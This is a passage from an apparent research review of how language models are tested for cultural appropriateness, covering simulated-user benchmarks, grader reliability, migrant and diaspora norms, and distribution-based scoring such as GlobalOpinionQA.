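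In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants to arrange a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. He starts with the hotel's fees and mentions only later that he wants to bring incense and an altar. A simulated user plays the father, using a description of his background and a plan for what to reveal at each stage. The model being tested sees only his messages. A grader has a hidden list of taboos and criteria for success, one of which is that the model should recommend getting written permission for the ritual items.

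Each of 18 models took part in 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a language of the region. The grader scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5. The average of the three scores ranged from 3.25 for Mistral Small to 4.28 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of avoiding all the hidden taboos and safety problems, at 91.0% of its conversations, compared with 68.4% for Mistral Small.

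The researchers sampled the 58 identities equally, with about 250 conversations each, whatever their share of the population. Japan, for example, has five identities: Shinto and Buddhist members of the majority, Okinawans, the indigenous Ainu, and Koreans whose families settled in Japan. A sample of the same size that matched Japan's population would probably include no Ainu users, so equal sampling is better for finding out whether a model serves small groups badly. But it makes the overall average harder to interpret. In Japan's case, the three small minorities account for 60% of the score. Someone who wants to know how well a model serves the typical user in Japan would have to reweight the results by population.

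The differences between identities were small. GPT-5 mini's average score varied by 0.165 points across identities, with lower scores for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims. The researchers treat this as a significant bias, but if scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of half a point, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 0.145 points among 58 groups that the model served equally well. The repeated low scores for South Asian minorities may still reflect a real difference. If so, the simulated users could be part of the cause, since the researchers warn that the quality of the generated conversations varies more for minorities and for languages with little online text.

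### A grader that is also the top scorer

GPT-5 mini had the best average score in *CultureConverse*, and it also played the user and graded the conversations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are from the same family, came second and third.

The researchers recognised this problem and checked the grader more thoroughly than Varadarajan and colleagues did. They had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations, with three ratings for each. GPT-5 mini came within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. It also agreed with people better than any of the other ten models the researchers tried as graders.

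Being within one point on a five-point scale is a lenient standard. A grader that gave every conversation a 4 would meet it whenever the human consensus was between 3 and 5. The comparison with people also favours the model, because a consensus of three people is less erratic, and so easier to match, than one person's rating.

The conversations in the check also differed from those in the test. They came from a training set in which the assistant could see the hidden criteria, so it tended to give better advice. The grader may be less accurate for the advice that models give without this help. Good average agreement also doesn't rule out a small bias towards models from the same family as the grader. The researchers could look for this bias by comparing human and automatic scores separately for each tested model.

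### A simulated town

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCultureBench*, tested models' actions as well as their words. They built a simulated town with 1,000 residents, whose ages, jobs and backgrounds follow census figures for Melbourne. The tested model plays one resident for a day, from 7:00 to 22:00, with a plan such as going to work and then meeting friends. Another model plays the other residents, with instructions to tempt the tested model's character into breaking norms.

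The norms come from CultureBank, the collection of comments from TikTok and Reddit. At each step, a grader checks every norm that matches the character's location and nationality, and calculates the share that the character has violated. Each norm counts equally, whether or not the original comments agreed about it.

Norm adherence was usually lower when a character dealt with people from more cultures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and Llama 3 8B was among the weakest:

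| Cultures among the other residents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norm adherence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, goals completed | Qwen3-14B, norm adherence | Llama 3 8B, norm adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that models often put finishing a task ahead of behaving appropriately. Gemini's results fit this conclusion, since its norm adherence fell by a third but its goal completion fell by only about a tenth.

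It is less clear that cultural diversity caused the fall. The grader applies only the norms of the main character's own nationality, so meeting people from seven cultures doesn't add conflicting norms. But it probably means meeting more people, all of whom are trying to tempt the character. The encounters also happen in different places, and Gemini's norm adherence was 0.78 in apartments, where characters mostly meet relatives, but 0.59 in restaurants. A better test would change only the companions' nationalities and keep their number and the place the same.

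The characters' nationalities are doubtful. The town's population is 8.2% Irish and 6.9% Scottish, which is plausible for Melbourne only if the figures record ancestry. The grader may therefore be judging characters whose great-grandparents left Ireland by norms that people on social media attribute to the Irish.

### What the grader's uncertainty covers

Pham and colleagues did more than the other teams to measure how often their grader is wrong. On 200 cases labelled by people, about one in eight of the violations it flagged were not violations according to the human labels, and it missed about one in eleven of the violations that people had identified.

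They also used conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single judgement with a set of candidate judgements. They first chose an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%. The grader then produced several judgements with reasons, and a rule fitted to another 200 labelled cases determined when to stop. At a 5% risk, at least one judgement in the set should match the human label in 95% of cases. In the tests, the error rate stayed within every chosen limit from 5% to 35%.

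The guarantee doesn't identify which judgement in the set is right. If the set contains both the judgement that a character broke a norm and the judgement that they didn't, it is certain to include the correct answer, but a person still has to decide between them. Researchers can use such cases to choose where to send human reviewers. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, which may not be true for a culture or location that the labelled cases rarely include.

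The method measures uncertainty about a single human label, so a grader can look certain and correct even when people in the culture disagree about the norm. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their norms may not capture variation within cultures, changes of context or the experience of diasporas. They recommend that future versions record uncertainty and disagreement about the norms themselves.

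### What simulated people cannot establish

Putting a norm into a conversation doesn't make it more accurate. *CCBench* takes its norms from Mosaica's guides, *LiveCultureBench* from social media comments, and *CultureConverse* draws some of its taboos from the Cultural Atlas and NormAd. If a guide is out of date, a model can lose marks for a response that suits how people live now. Of these four benchmarks, only *Culturally-Aware Conversations* bases its reference answers on what people from each culture said they would find appropriate, with three people per country.

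Simulated users can also have the same biases as the models being tested. If GPT-5.2 overestimates how indirectly Nepali patients speak, its Nepali personas will speak too indirectly. A tested model with the same bias will interpret these personas correctly but may misread a real patient who speaks plainly. Models asked to answer for real survey respondents exaggerated how much some attributes predict people's views, so simulated users may well be exaggerated in the same way.

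Asking people to review the scenarios catches some of these problems. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had people from five cultures review 100 of their 1,264 simulated scenarios. The reviewers found 96% of these acceptable and plausible, and 90% free of stereotypes. The stereotypes they found were mostly about Japanese women. However, reviewers can only judge whether a scene is plausible, so their ratings don't show how often it happens in real life.

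In long conversations, models also gradually stop behaving like the character they are supposed to play, so Liu and colleagues limited each conversation to four turns. To test whether models can learn an unstated norm, they repeated each situation three times. The other character withheld what the model's character wanted until the model behaved appropriately, and the model received a score after each conversation. Small models generally followed the norms better when they could keep notes between conversations. This is evidence that they can learn from a simulated person's reactions, but real people may hide their annoyance and don't give scores.

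Simulations are more reliable for testing whether a cue affects a model's advice. A researcher could give a model two versions of a dialogue that differ only in whether the patient fasts, and compare the times it recommends for taking the tablet. The comparison would be valid even if the patient resembled no real Afghan. To find out how many Afghan patients want such advice, or whether those who fast would find it useful, researchers would have to ask them.

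## Migrants, their descendants and peoples divided by borders

*CCBench* randomly selects which Afghan norms a simulated patient follows. Real migrants also keep some norms and give up others, a process psychologists have studied for decades. Their findings don't support the idea that a migrant's norms lie about halfway between those of the old country and the new one.

### Two questions instead of one scale

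The best-known account of acculturation, the change that follows when people from different cultures come into lasting contact, is that of Berry (1997), in *Immigration, Acculturation, and Adaptation*. He argues that migrants face two separate questions: how much of their original culture to keep, and how far to take part in the wider society. The answers combine into four strategies:

| | Takes part in the wider society | Avoids it |
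|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original culture | integration | separation |
| Gives it up | assimilation | marginalisation |

On a single scale from Turkish to Swedish, people can become more Swedish only by becoming less Turkish. If there is a separate question for each culture, someone can score as more Swedish and still score as just as Turkish. A group's average can also hide differences between its members. If half of a group keeps the old country's rule about shoes and the other half adopts the new country's, the average is exactly halfway between the two countries, even though each member follows one country's rule.

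The same person may also use different strategies in different places. Berry notes that migrants may try to keep more of their culture at home and in their ethnic community than at work or in politics. Contact between cultures can also produce customs that neither had before, or provoke people into resisting change. Some of its effects appear only years later.

Migrants do not always choose their strategy. If the majority shuts them out, they are segregated, even if they appear to have chosen separation. Two people who both follow the norms of their heritage culture may therefore do so for very different reasons.

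The four strategies work less well as labels for people. According to *The Convergence Between Cultural Psychology and Developmental Science*, studies that survey people once usually find separated and assimilated groups and several kinds of bicultural people, but hardly anyone who is marginalised. Studies that follow people over time are less likely to find all four. *Digital Anchors, Diasporic Spaces*, an analysis of 852 posts from Facebook groups for Polish migrants in Scotland, criticises the scheme for missing how much adaptation varies between areas of life. A benchmark that replaced "Polish" with "integrated Pole" would still use one label for someone who behaves differently at work and at home.

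### Switching between cultural frames

People who know two cultures well may also interpret the same situation differently depending on which culture they have just been reminded of, which psychologists call cultural frame switching. In an experiment described in 2000, Ying-yi Hong and her colleagues showed students in Hong Kong pictures associated with either China or the United States, such as a dragon or Superman, then asked them why one fish in a drawing was swimming ahead of the others. Students who had seen the Chinese pictures more often explained this by what the other fish were doing, while those who had seen the American pictures more often explained it by something about the fish in front.

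The experiment was about explanations, not norms, and the students had grown up with two cultures in one city rather than migrating. But if norms work similarly, a bicultural person has no single answer for a benchmark to record. Her answer to the shoe question could depend on whether the questionnaire mentions her grandmother's flat or a colleague's, and perhaps on the questionnaire's language.

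### Stricter than either country

Krueger, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden*, tested directly whether migrants' norms lie between those of their old and new countries. Swedes have looser hygiene norms than people in most countries, so the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that immigrants would be stricter than Swedes but looser than people in their countries of origin.

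Researchers surveyed 447 recent immigrants from 12 countries, including Brazil, China, Iran, Poland and the United States. Participants ticked the situations in which people should wash their hands and the places where it is inappropriate to spit, and said how often people should brush their teeth. The researchers compared the answers with those of 203 Swedes and 4,963 people in the 12 countries, adjusting for age, gender and views on abortion, divorce and homosexuality.

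The table shows each group's strictness relative to the Swedes, in the units of the statistical model. The last column shows the halfway point between the Swedes and the countries of origin.

| | Swedes | People in the countries of origin | Immigrants to Sweden | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwashing | 0 | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| Spitting | 0 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Toothbrushing | 0 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

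The hypothesis failed for all three. Immigrants were about as strict on toothbrushing as people in their countries of origin. They were stricter on handwashing and spitting than people in either their countries of origin or their host countries, so no weighted average of the two groups' answers could have predicted theirs.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that newcomers are unsure of the local rules and know that looking dirty is riskier than looking fussy, especially for people who already face prejudice. Being extra careful is then the safest choice. This would explain why the effect appears for handwashing and spitting, which other people can see, but not for toothbrushing. However, the researchers coded toothbrushing answers on only four levels of strictness, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

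Several features of the design leave some doubt about the result. Nobody surveyed the immigrants before they moved, so they may already have been stricter than their compatriots. The comparison data date from 2019, while the immigrants answered in May 2021, during the Covid pandemic. The researchers removed the two handwashing items on which norms had become stricter around the world, but norms on other items may have changed a little too. The adjustment for moral views could also exaggerate the result. If living in Sweden makes immigrants more liberal in general, including less strict about hygiene, comparing them with equally liberal people in their old country removes some of the change the study was meant to detect.

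### Whether diasporas keep older norms

Many people believe that diasporas keep the norms their old country had when they left, while norms in that country change. The Cultural Atlas, many of whose contributors live in Australia, warns readers about something like this. Testing the belief requires three measurements: the old country's norms when the migrants left, its norms today, and the migrants' own norms. The Swedish survey has only the last two.

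That survey does include some evidence against a general freeze. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how justifiable people find homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the average was 0.67 in the countries of origin, 0.83 among the immigrants and 0.87 among Swedes. The immigrants were therefore about four fifths of the way to the Swedish average on these questions, but on handwashing they were further from the Swedes than people in their countries of origin were. They may have held liberal views before they left, and these averages aren't adjusted for age or gender. Still, neither "traditional" nor "assimilated" describes this group on both topics.

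The immigrants' strictness about hygiene is also unlikely to come from preserving old norms. They had arrived recently, so norms in their countries of origin had little time to loosen after they left, and the pandemic had if anything made those norms stricter.

The belief that migrants keep the norms of the time they left would be hard to test for many everyday norms. In the surveys by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, average ratings barely changed in twenty years, so someone who left in 2003 and kept all of that year's norms would answer much like someone who stayed. Differences would be easier to find for norms that have changed, such as those about wearing headphones.

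### Following the old country online

Khatua, Jurgens and Weber (2025), in *Digital Diasporas*, measured a different kind of retention. Facebook tells advertisers how many of its users are interested in a topic and how many used to live in another country. The researchers collected these figures for immigrants in the United States from Bangladesh, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam, using topics specific to each country, such as bossa nova or the Indian Premier League. Their measure is a ratio:

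cultural retention = share of immigrants interested in the topics ÷ share of people in the home country interested in them

If 40% of Brazilian immigrants and 50% of Brazilians in Brazil are interested in bossa nova, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio above 1 means immigrants are more interested than people in their home country.

Retention was higher among immigrants from countries that differ more from the United States in income and on most of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. It was also higher in larger immigrant communities, and lower among immigrants from Germany and France than among those from the poorer countries. Age, gender, education and type of phone (a rough sign of wealth) explained only about 3% of the variation between groups. Adding the distances on five cultural dimensions raised this to 55%. The paper's tables show that retention fell with distance on one of the five, indulgence,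 though it is called individualism in the text.

The 55% is weak evidence that cultural distance matters. The 214 demographic groups in the analysis come from only eight countries, and every group from the same country has the same cultural distance. When Khatua and colleagues replaced the distances with an average for each country, they explained 54%. The five distances therefore do little more than distinguish the eight countries, and many other differences between those countries would do this equally well.

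Interest in a country's music or food is also poor evidence that someone follows its norms. A person can watch every Indian cricket match without ever asking guests to remove their shoes. Some topics may also favour immigrants, such as Texas de Brazil, a steakhouse chain from Texas that appears on the Brazilian list. The ratio doesn't include interest in American culture, so a high value is consistent with both integration and separation. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers how long immigrants have been in the country, and its category covers people who have lived abroad, which leaves out most of the immigrants' American-born children.

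*Revisiting acculturation research with big data* (Gabrielli, 2025) compared the Facebook interests of Italian speakers in 16 countries with those of local users and of people in Italy. As one might expect, the Italian speakers were more interested than locals in topics typical of Italian heritage, but less interested than people in Italy. That range runs from almost local to almost Italian, however, and no single type of acculturation fitted their interests as a whole. The communities fell into three clusters, in Latin America, the English-speaking countries and continental Europe, so even the Italian diaspora consists of several groups.

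### Parents and children

According to straight-line assimilation, the classic theory of how immigrant families change across generations, the longer a family stays, the more it resembles the majority. Sociologists in Chicago developed the theory in the twentieth century. Early European immigrants to the United States seemed to fit it, but many later immigrants from Latin America and Asia did not (*Rock, Rap, or Reggaeton?*, 2019). Poorer families often settle in poor neighbourhoods, where their children may adopt the norms and styles of other minorities, such as African Americans.

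A scale running from Mexico to white America then can't accurately describe the norms of some children of Mexican migrants. A benchmark that compared them only with those two populations would describe them as partly Mexican and partly assimilated, even though they may closely resemble a third group that the benchmark did not sample.

First-generation immigrants aren't all culturally close to their country of origin, either. The same study found that Mexican immigrants' musical tastes on Facebook were already fairly similar to those of Americans. *Studying Migrant Assimilation Through Facebook Interests* (Dubois, Zagheni and Garimella, 2018) found that Arabic-speaking migrants in Germany varied in how assimilated their interests were, depending on their demographics, language and country of origin.

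### How few tests involve migrants

Researchers have hardly begun to test models against the norms of real diasporas. No published benchmark appears to score models separately against migrants' answers and their children's answers to the same questions about norms.

The closest study is about values. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and scored how close the models' answers were to those of 50,116 people, with 1 meaning identical answers. Models were slightly closer than average to people with a Western immigration background and slightly further from those with a non-Western one. However, scores for groups with different backgrounds differed by only 0.0068, while those for Sweden and Bulgaria differed by 0.0896, about 13 times as much.

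This small gap doesn't mean models understand migrants well, because the prompts didn't mention migrants or any other group. The scores measure whose values the models' default answers resemble. The category also combines migrants with migrants' children, and people from many countries, so differences between them may cancel out. How people saw themselves mattered somewhat more. Those who didn't feel part of the ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average.

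Some benchmarks probably include migrants without identifying them. For *CuRe* (2025), a test of image generators, researchers recruited people by nationality to judge pictures of their culture. These people identified more with the culture of their nationality than with that of the country where they lived, especially if they were from Africa, Asia or South America. The researchers took this as a sign that many were immigrants. *CuRe* counts their judgements under their nationality.

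Other studies involve migrants but don't test norms. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) and *The News Says, the Bot Says* (2025) are about how newcomers use chatbots. For *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4o, now an old model, ten times to imagine a refugee family new to Canada. It described a Muslim family from the Middle East every time. This finding is about how the model portrays refugees and doesn't depend on what refugees in Canada think.

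*Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests which language chatbots use to reply to invented users who mix two languages. Its rule is that a user with limited or working ability in a second language should get a reply mainly in their first, while a fluent user should get one that follows the language of the question. Twenty-five speakers of Korean and English chose suitable replies for these users, and 70.6% of their 1,948 choices fitted the rule, rising to 81.4% for users with limited ability. Models mostly followed the language of the latest question instead. When English speakers with limited Korean wrote a question mainly in Korean, one small model replied appropriately 2.0% of the time.

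These results concern only the choice of language. Someone who wants explanations in Korean may or may not follow Korean norms.

### A survey with separate generations

Suppose researchers ask people whether guests should take off their shoes. They sample residents of the home country, the majority population of the host country, and the diaspora, which they divide by generation. The figures are invented:

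| Sample | Say yes | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the home country | 80% | yes |
| Majority population of the host country | 20% | no |
| First-generation migrants | 75% | yes |
| Second generation | 35% | no |
| Both generations together, in equal numbers | 55% | yes |

The pooled figure of 55% describes neither generation, although it is close to the 50% we would expect if the diaspora fell halfway between the two countries. The migrants differ by 5 points from the people in the country they left, and their children differ by 15 points from the majority they grew up among. A benchmark that stored "yes" for the whole diaspora would give the wrong majority answer for the second generation, 65% of whom say no.

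The pooled figure also depends on the mix of generations. If the second generation grew to 70% of the sample, the figure would fall to 47% and the stored answer would change to "no", even though nobody had changed their mind.

Pooling also hides differences between models. One model estimates 55% for both generations, and another correctly estimates 75% and 35%. Both match the pooled figure of 55%, but the first model is wrong by 20 points for each generation.

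Generation is therefore worth recording, but it is a coarse category. A girl who moves from Dhaka to Detroit at four and her grandmother who moves at seventy are both first-generation migrants. Age at migration distinguishes them, and the year of migration is needed to test whether people keep the norms of the time when they left. The effects of age, age at migration and years since migration are hard to separate, because a person's age is always the sum of the other two. If older migrants are stricter, the cause could be their age, their age when they arrived or how long they have been away. The home-country sample helps because it shows how much opinion varies with age among people who never left.

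Answers may also depend on the setting. The 35% for the second generation might be an average of 60% who say yes about their parents' home and 10% who say yes about a friend's. In that case, at least half of the second generation would apply different rules in the two places, because no more than 10% could say yes to both. The 35% figure would then be as misleading for them as 55% was for the diaspora. Researchers can ask each participant about both settings without a larger sample, but they need one to divide people by generation. With 200 people in each generation, the margins of error for 75% and 35% are about 6 and 7 percentage points.

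Finally, the researchers should ask participants how they describe themselves, and let them give more than one answer. A woman born in Detroit to Bangladeshi parents may call herself Bangladeshi, American, Bengali, Muslim or several of these. People with the same history describe themselves differently, and those differences may go with different norms. Asking also means that researchers don't decide for participants which country's figures they belong in. The researchers should still record each participant's generation and any age at migration, since they can't reliably infer these from a self-description.

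### Peoples who never moved

A trans-border community, such as the Kurds or the Sami, is a people with a shared identity whose homeland is divided by state borders. Its members may never have migrated. Berry distinguishes groups that moved into a new culture from groups, such as indigenous peoples, that had a new culture brought to them where they already lived. A Kachin farmer in Myanmar and a Jingpo farmer in China belong to closely related communities, and neither lives in a host country, so it makes no sense to ask at what age they migrated or which generation of migrants they belong to. Nor does it make sense to treat the culture on one side of the border as the original and the other as a departure from it.

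A people can be both divided by borders and dispersed by migration. The Hmong live in China, where their official name is Miao, and in Laos, Vietnam, Thailand and Myanmar. Many went to the United States as refugees after 1975.

Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied how models describe nine peoples along China's southwestern border, including the Dai, Miao, Wa, Jingpo and Lahu. They looked for what they call identity ossification, where a model describes a people who live on both sides of a border as if they belonged to only one state. This is a form of methodological nationalism that appears in a model's answers rather than in a benchmark's design.

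For each people, the researchers compiled a reference document from published scholarship and wrote 11 open questions, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people." They paired each open question with a yes-or-no question about a relevant tie across the border. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered in English and Chinese, which gave 396 pairs of answers. The models answered the two questions in a pair separately, so neither answer could influence the other.

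A Claude model then scored the open answers from 1 to 3 on four points, for a total between 4 and 12:

| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties across the border | not mentioned | mentioned without detail | described explicitly |
| Identity | one fixed category | some hesitation | fluid identity treated as legitimate |
| Culture on both sides | treated as unrelated | similarity noted | shared origins described |
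| Organisation of the answer | centred on one state | several states, but still centred on them | centred on the community |

The scores measure how an answer presents the people, not whether it is accurate. An answer about the Wa that correctly described their life in Yunnan but never mentioned Myanmar scored 4.

To check the model's scoring, nine people, one for each community, each scored 16 answers. The intraclass correlation between their total scores and the model's was 0.75, where 1 would mean identical scores. This is reasonably good agreement, but they used the same reference documents as the model, so the check can't detect mistakes in those documents or one-sidedness in the scoring rules.

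### Correct facts and one-sided descriptions

Sun and colleagues also read the low-scoring answers and identified five recurring patterns, such as presenting a people as simply one of China's minorities or adding their relatives abroad as an afterthought. Another Claude model labelled all the answers, marking at least one pattern in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. The overall rate was 32.8%, which implies an average of about 29% for the other two combinations of model and language. The nine annotators checked the scores but not these labels, so the percentages are less certain than the scores.

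Both models showed the patterns more often in Chinese. One pattern, replacing an answer with official language about minority policy, appeared 14 times, all in DeepSeek's answers. When asked in Chinese whether someone can be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, a name for the wider Kachin people, DeepSeek replied that the Jingpo are one of China's 56 ethnic groups and did not answer the question.

Ignorance of the facts can't explain all of this. DeepSeek failed 32 of the 99 factual questions in Chinese, but 62 of its 99 open answers showed one of the patterns, so at least 30 of those 62 came from pairs in which it answered the factual question correctly.

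The researchers also compared the scores of open answers in pairs where the model passed the factual question with those where it failed:

| | Average score, passed | Average score, failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.99 | 8.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.84 | 8.29 |
| Both models | 8.50 | 8.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.45 | 8.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Sun and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from how models frame their answers, not from missing knowledge, though they note that a null result can't prove this. Only 80 of the 396 factual answers were wrong or unclear. Judging by the published p-value, the true difference for the two main models could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9 points, so factual knowledge might still help somewhat. The factual answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the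 same questions three times, the models gave the same answer every time in 84% of cases.

Some of the one-sidedness may come from the names used in the questions. "Dai" is the official Chinese name for several groups within a larger family of Tai-speaking peoples, as the researchers note in their own reference document. A model that answers "Where do Dai people primarily live?" with "Yunnan" is arguably answering the question as asked. The effect may be stronger in Chinese, where the name marks an official ethnic category, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between languages. They could test for this effect by asking about the Akha instead of the Hani, or the Kachin instead of the Jingpo. If the answers then centred on Thailand or Myanmar, the models would be following the name in the question rather than favouring China.

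None of the questions are about how people should behave, so the study doesn't measure whether models know these peoples' norms. A survey of norms could adapt the design for diasporas by sampling Kachin people in Myanmar, Jingpo people in China and the majority population of each state. Setting and self-description would still be worth recording, along with the language of each person's schooling, which may differ across the border. The survey would need different participants, however. Sun and colleagues required annotators to be trained in ethnology and to belong to the community, because many members didn't know about their people's historical ties across the border. Trained annotators are better judges of questions about history, but a survey of norms needs untrained members to answer questions such as whether a guest should take off their shoes.

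## Scoring models against disagreement among people

If 35% of second-generation migrants think guests should take off their shoes, a benchmark that records only "no" for the group leaves out their view. A benchmark builder who has surveyed enough people can record the percentage instead, but then needs a way to score models against it.

### Alternatives to a single reference answer

In the invented survey described at the start, 600 of 1,000 people say a guest should remove their shoes and 400 say the guest need not. The table shows how three models would score under each of four ways the benchmark could store this result.

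| What the benchmark stores | Model that always says "yes" | Model that says "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in 40% | Model that says opinion is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| "Yes" and "no", both accepted | 100% | 100% | depends on the grader |
| "No consensus" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% yes, 40% no | 0.51 | 1 | no score unless it gives figures |

Accepting several answers works when practices exist side by side, like chopsticks and spoons in *CulturalBench*. On a yes-or-no question, accepting both answers makes every response correct. With more options, the benchmark's builder has to decide how much support an answer needs to count as correct, and a model can still get full marks without ever mentioning the less popular answers.

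Labeling divided questions "no consensus" keeps them in the test. INDICA left a region's answer blank when fewer than four of its five respondents agreed, and could have used this label instead. But a label that covers everything below 80% agreement treats a 50–50 split the same as a 75–25 split.

Storing the response distribution keeps the most information. CultureBank's agreement levels resemble such a distribution, but they are shares of comments rather than of people. A builder can also store a distribution for each region or generation and score models on each one separately, although the figures are less precise for smaller groups.

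### How GlobalOpinionQA compares distributions

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built the best-known benchmark of this kind, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave each option and the share of people in each country who chose it. The score for a question is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, and a country's score is the average over its questions.

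The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. For the shoe question and a model that always says "yes", the steps are:

1. Average the distributions. The people are at 0.6 yes and 0.4 no, and the model is at 1 and 0, so the average is 0.8 yes and 0.2 no.
2. Measure how far the people are from the average: 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = −0.249 + 0.400 = 0.151.
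3. Measure how far the model is from it: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.322.
4. Take the mean of these two numbers, which is 0.236. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. Take the square root, 0.486, which is the distance, and subtract it from 1. The score is 0.51.

The same model is 100% accurate against the majority answer. A model that tosses a coin scores 0.91, because its 50–50 split is close to people's 60–40 split. A model that always says "no" scores 0.37. The coin-tossing model does well only because people are divided. If 95% of people said yes, the coin-tossing model would score 0.55 and the model that always says "yes" would score 0.84.

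Scores from different studies are hard to compare, because small differences in the formula can change them a lot. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, a study of whether people think one sentence follows from another, also takes the square root. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) doesn't, although it cites Durmus and colleagues for its measure. Without the square root, the model that always answers "yes" scores 0.76 instead of 0.51. With the square root but natural logarithms instead of base 2, it scores 0.60. Durmus and colleagues don't specify which base they use.

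The measure also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "agree strongly". A model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "disagree strongly" both score 0, though the first is nearly right. The Wasserstein distance would give the first model a better score, because it measures how far a model's answers have to move along the scale to match the country's. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses Jensen–Shannon for unordered options and Wasserstein for ordered ones, while *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both and their average.

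### What the comparison found

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, made by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages.

The model's distributions were also far more concentrated on one answer than people's were. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

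Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers but did not make them varied. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

Such a probability may not be an estimate of how many Russians hold the view, because the prompt asks about "someone". A model might put all its probability on the most common answer even if it could accurately report that opinion was split. This doesn't explain the reply here, since "acceptable" was the most common answer, but a low score can result from how a model answers as well as from gaps in its information about public opinion. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback, as chatbots are, tend to concentrate their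 probability on fewer options than models without that training.

They also concede that their national figures hide variation within countries, and they leave open how to treat a country whose people disagree. The figures show how many people dissent, which a single reference answer wouldn't, but don't show who those people are.

### Sampling error and the highest possible score

A survey's response distribution is an estimate, so even a perfect model will rarely get a perfect score. Suppose the population splits 60–40 and a model predicts exactly that. If the benchmark asked only five people, the model would score about 0.84 on average, because the five would often split 4–1 or 2–3. With 50 people it would average about 0.95, and with 1,000 about 0.99. A model that scores 0.84 against five respondents may therefore already be predicting the population's split correctly.

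Benchmark builders can estimate this ceiling by randomly splitting the respondents in half and comparing the halves. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) did this for labels that people gave to passages from the debates. The average divergence between two groups of people was 0.35. GPT-5's divergence from people was 0.47, and a random baseline's was 0.69. GPT-5 therefore covered about two thirds of the distance from the random baseline to the human figure, though it would look poor against a target of 0. Combining several models reduced the divergence to 0.39. Half a sample is noisier than the whole, so a good model could beat the human figure.

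An interval around the score is also useful. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, in which a program draws thousands of new samples from the original respondents, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and recalculates the score for each. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports 95% bootstrap intervals. For the 1,000 people in the shoe survey, the model that always says "yes" would have an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54. If the survey had asked five people and three had said yes, the score would still be 0.51, but values from about 0.18 to 0.84 would be plausible.

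Confidence intervals don't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Surveys often publish weights that count respondents from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less, but weights can't correct for groups with no respondents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies survey weights before comparing the distributions of models' answers with public opinion in Asia.

### Testing whether a group shares one answer

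A 60–40 split on one question can arise in two ways. The group may contain two camps with different rules, or there may be a single rule that only 20% of people know while the other 80% guess at random, so that 20% + 40% = 60% give the right answer. A set of related questions can distinguish these cases, because people in the same camp will keep agreeing with each other.

Anthropologists have a method for this called cultural consensus theory, which infers from agreement among respondents whether they share one set of answers, and what it is. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, designed it for researchers who arrive in a community without knowing either the right answers or which informants to trust. It makes three assumptions:

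- every question has one correct answer for the whole group
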